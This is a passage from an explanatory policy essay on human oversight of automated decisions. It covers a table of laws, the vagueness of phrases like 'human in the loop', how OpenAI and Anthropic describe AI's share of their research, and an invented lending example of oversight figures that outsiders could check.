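| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | The reviewer's own view, recorded before she saw the AI's, and proof that she could act on it | Automated-decision rules in force since February 2026 |
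| AI Act, Article 6(3) | The supplier's written assessment, and a record of what happens to each case the software sorts | High-risk rules apply from December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Training records, and tests in which staff override or stop the system | As for Article 6(3) |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Labelling, and trials showing that clinicians have time to use it | Final guidance, not binding in itself |
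| Arizona HB 2175 | The medical director's notes on each denial, with times | In force since July 2026 |
| California SB 1120 | The clinician's reasons, with reference to the patient's own record | In force since January 2025 |
| California SB 947 | Grounds for the dismissal that don't come from the software | Passed by the legislature and sent to the governor |

### "Decision support" and "human in the loop"

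Most people affected by these systems will never see such records. They are more likely to read a phrase on a website or in a letter.

"Decision support" suggests that a person makes every decision and the software helps. At the hypothetical hospital with a 1% cut-off, that can be true only of the minority of scans that the radiologist reads. The phrase also doesn't show how often the person departs from the software's advice.

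The FDA regulates some "clinical decision support" software in American hospitals, but not all of it. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the agency divides this software into "device" and "non-device" kinds. A company's marketing can affect which kind its software is, and Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that intended use and marketing still determine much of the regulatory risk. A company contradicts itself if it tells the FDA that doctors can check every recommendation but tells hospitals that doctors no longer need to.

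The phrase "human in the loop" does not specify where in the process the person is or what she is there to do. It could describe an officer who decides with the AI's advice, one who sees only the referred cases, or one who has a day to veto the AI's choice. Crick cites work by Crootof and colleagues on the roles people may have in such systems, such as correcting mistakes, justifying decisions, taking responsibility, slowing things down or dealing with the people affected. A call-centre worker who explains a refusal to an applicant has the last of these roles, so she is in the loop even if she cannot change the decision.

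The phrase "meaningful human control" isn't much clearer. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report on autonomous weapons by the campaign group Article 36. It then spread to other uses of AI, but it still has no universally accepted definition, and its supporters disagree about how to put it into practice. Liu and Xu propose that AI should decide low-risk matters, make supervised suggestions on moderate-risk ones and only support people on high-risk ones. Somebody still has to decide which matters are high-risk. Liu and Xu also require that when a doctor corrects an AI's diagnosis, the correction must take effect. Outsiders could test that much more easily than whether control is "meaningful".

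"A person makes the final decision" is more definite. It is false for the unread scans, and misleading if the person approves whatever arrives.

### How two AI companies describe their own research

The laws above protect the people a decision is about, so they have little bearing on how an AI company chooses its next experiment. Outsiders depend largely on the company's own account of who makes such choices. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of how they divide research between people and AI.

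OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said that "people still set our research priorities". Anthropic said in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February.

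Anthropic uses "lead" for work at a level of automation it calls AL4, which Claude does under human supervision. In ordinary English, the word also suggests a large say in where a project goes. The 26% is a share of the work, not of final decisions, and it doesn't alone show whether the supervisors redirect Claude every day or approve nearly everything it does.

The number depends heavily on the verb used. In *When AI builds itself*, in June, Anthropic said that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. A reader might conclude from that figure alone that Claude was doing most of the research, or from the 26% alone that it had a minor part. Both figures can be accurate, because writing code is only one part of research, and someone else may have decided what the code should do.

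Anthropic also notes that it used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. This made it practical to rate a large amount of work, but the ratings would overstate the models' role if they undercounted the help the models received. Anthropic could have people rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings, and publish how often the two sets of ratings agree.

OpenAI's account is more explicit about who makes the final decision, but only on priorities. Within a project, someone also has to decide which results to trust and when to give up on an idea. An AI that made those choices could strongly influence the research without setting its priorities. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), reported that a person had to intervene in over half of the AI's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. This figure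 is more useful because it shows that the AI often couldn't finish by itself. But it covers only successful tasks, and "intervention" might mean correcting a serious mistake or answering a simple question.

These two accounts can't show which company has given its AI more control. OpenAI describes the hardest kind of task its system can do, while Anthropic describes how much work of a certain kind Claude does. To make a comparison possible, each company would also have to report how often people reject the AI's proposals and whether those rejections turn out to be right.

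### What a checkable description would state

A better description would make claims that someone outside the organisation could check. The following example uses invented figures for a year in which the lender received 10,000 applications.

| Item | The lender's statement | A way to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The board set it at 0.80, counting a repaid loan as a gain of 10 and a default as a loss of 40 | Board minutes and the software's settings |
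| Cases examined | Officers examined 3,500 applications, of which 3,000 came with the AI's estimate; the AI decided 6,500 alone | System logs |
| Time | Officers spent six minutes on average on the 3,000, and under a minute on 12% of them | Logs and staff hours |
| Overrides | Officers overrode the AI 240 times, 180 times to refuse a loan and 60 times to grant one | A sample of files |
| Success of overrides | Of 60 loans granted against the AI's advice two years earlier, 50 repaid | Repayment records |
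| Planted errors | Officers caught 28 of 40 | An auditor who chooses the files |
| Unknown outcomes | None of this year's loans has run its full term, and nobody will learn whether the 4,200 refused applicants would have repaid | Totals that match the other rows |

The first row matters because whoever sets the threshold decides far more cases than any officer. The threshold may have come with the software rather than been chosen by anyone at the lender. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, though those organisations are often less able to identify the risks. If the supplier chose the threshold, a regulator should know that before it blames the lender. The lender should also state what the AI predicts, because choosing what to predict involves a judgement about what matters.

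The share of cases that officers examined depends on which cases the lender counts. Officers examined 35% of all applications, but if the AI alone made 3,400 of the 4,200 refusals, they examined only 19% of refusals. The lender should give both figures, since the second is the one that would interest a refused applicant.

The average review time is easy to check roughly against the hours the officers worked. At six minutes each, 3,000 applications take 300 hours, so if the officers spent only 90 hours on them, the average was under two minutes. An officer who studies one file for an hour and signs nine others unread still averages six minutes, so the statement also includes the share of applications that took under a minute.

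The lender can report results only for the overrides that approved a loan. Of those 60 loans, 50 were repaid, and all 60 together earned 100 after losses, a slight profit. With so few loans, the true repayment rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 91%, and the lender needs 80% to break even. The 180 overrides that refused a loan will never have outcomes, so a claim that "our officers' overrides improve results" would rest only on the 60 approvals.

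None of this would show an applicant what happened to her own file, so she needs a short statement about it. She might read that the AI estimated her chance of repaying at 0.78, that the lender requires 0.80, that nobody read her application, and that an officer will read it if she asks by a certain date. If an officer did read it, the statement should include whether the officer saw the AI's estimate first.

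British public bodies publish records of the algorithmic tools they use under the government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. A record describes how a tool fits into a decision, how often staff use it, what human review takes place and how someone can appeal. The standard makes it easier to find out that a system exists, but a reader would still need results, such as how many planted errors the reviewers caught, to know whether the review works.

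### Cost, gaming and false reassurance

A description like this takes work. Most of the figures would come from logs that the lender's software could keep automatically, and reading 40 planted files at six minutes each takes four hours. Tracking overrides for two years and paying an outside auditor would cost more, and the expense would be harder on a small credit union than on a national bank. A rule could also require too much from organisations whose software does nothing important. HR Dive reported that when Newsom vetoed California's earlier bill, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". That is a good reason to limit the full description to serious decisions, such as dismissals and denials of care, and to let a small organisation report on a sample.

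People would also learn to produce numbers that look good. If a regulator expected officers to spend six minutes on each file and override the AI 5% of the time, they could leave files open while they did something else and override it at random. An organisation can publish accurate figures that don't describe its reviews, such as Cigna's figure for claims paid automatically. The share of planted errors that officers catch is harder to fake than time or override rates, provided that an outsider chooses the errors and the officers can't tell they were planted.

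Being candid can put an organisation at a disadvantage. The lender that admits nobody read 6,500 applications also supplies evidence that it made thousands of automated decisions under Article 22. A competitor whose officers sign every file unread can claim that people made all its decisions and report fewer duties. If disclosure is voluntary, the competitor has every reason to stay vague. Regulators could reduce that advantage by requiring the same figures from both and testing whether the competitor's officers catch planted errors. They could also give some protection to organisations that report their own failures, but too much would let a lender admit to a bad system and keep using it.

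The third objection is that detailed figures may make people trust a system that doesn't deserve it. Green made a similar criticism of rules requiring human oversight. Every row of the lender's table could be accurate even if its records counted bad loans as repaid or the planted errors were unusually easy to spot. Applicants may also take a regulator's acceptance of the description as approval of the system. To reduce this risk, the lender could move the unknown outcomes from the bottom to the top, and a regulator could state which figures it had checked.
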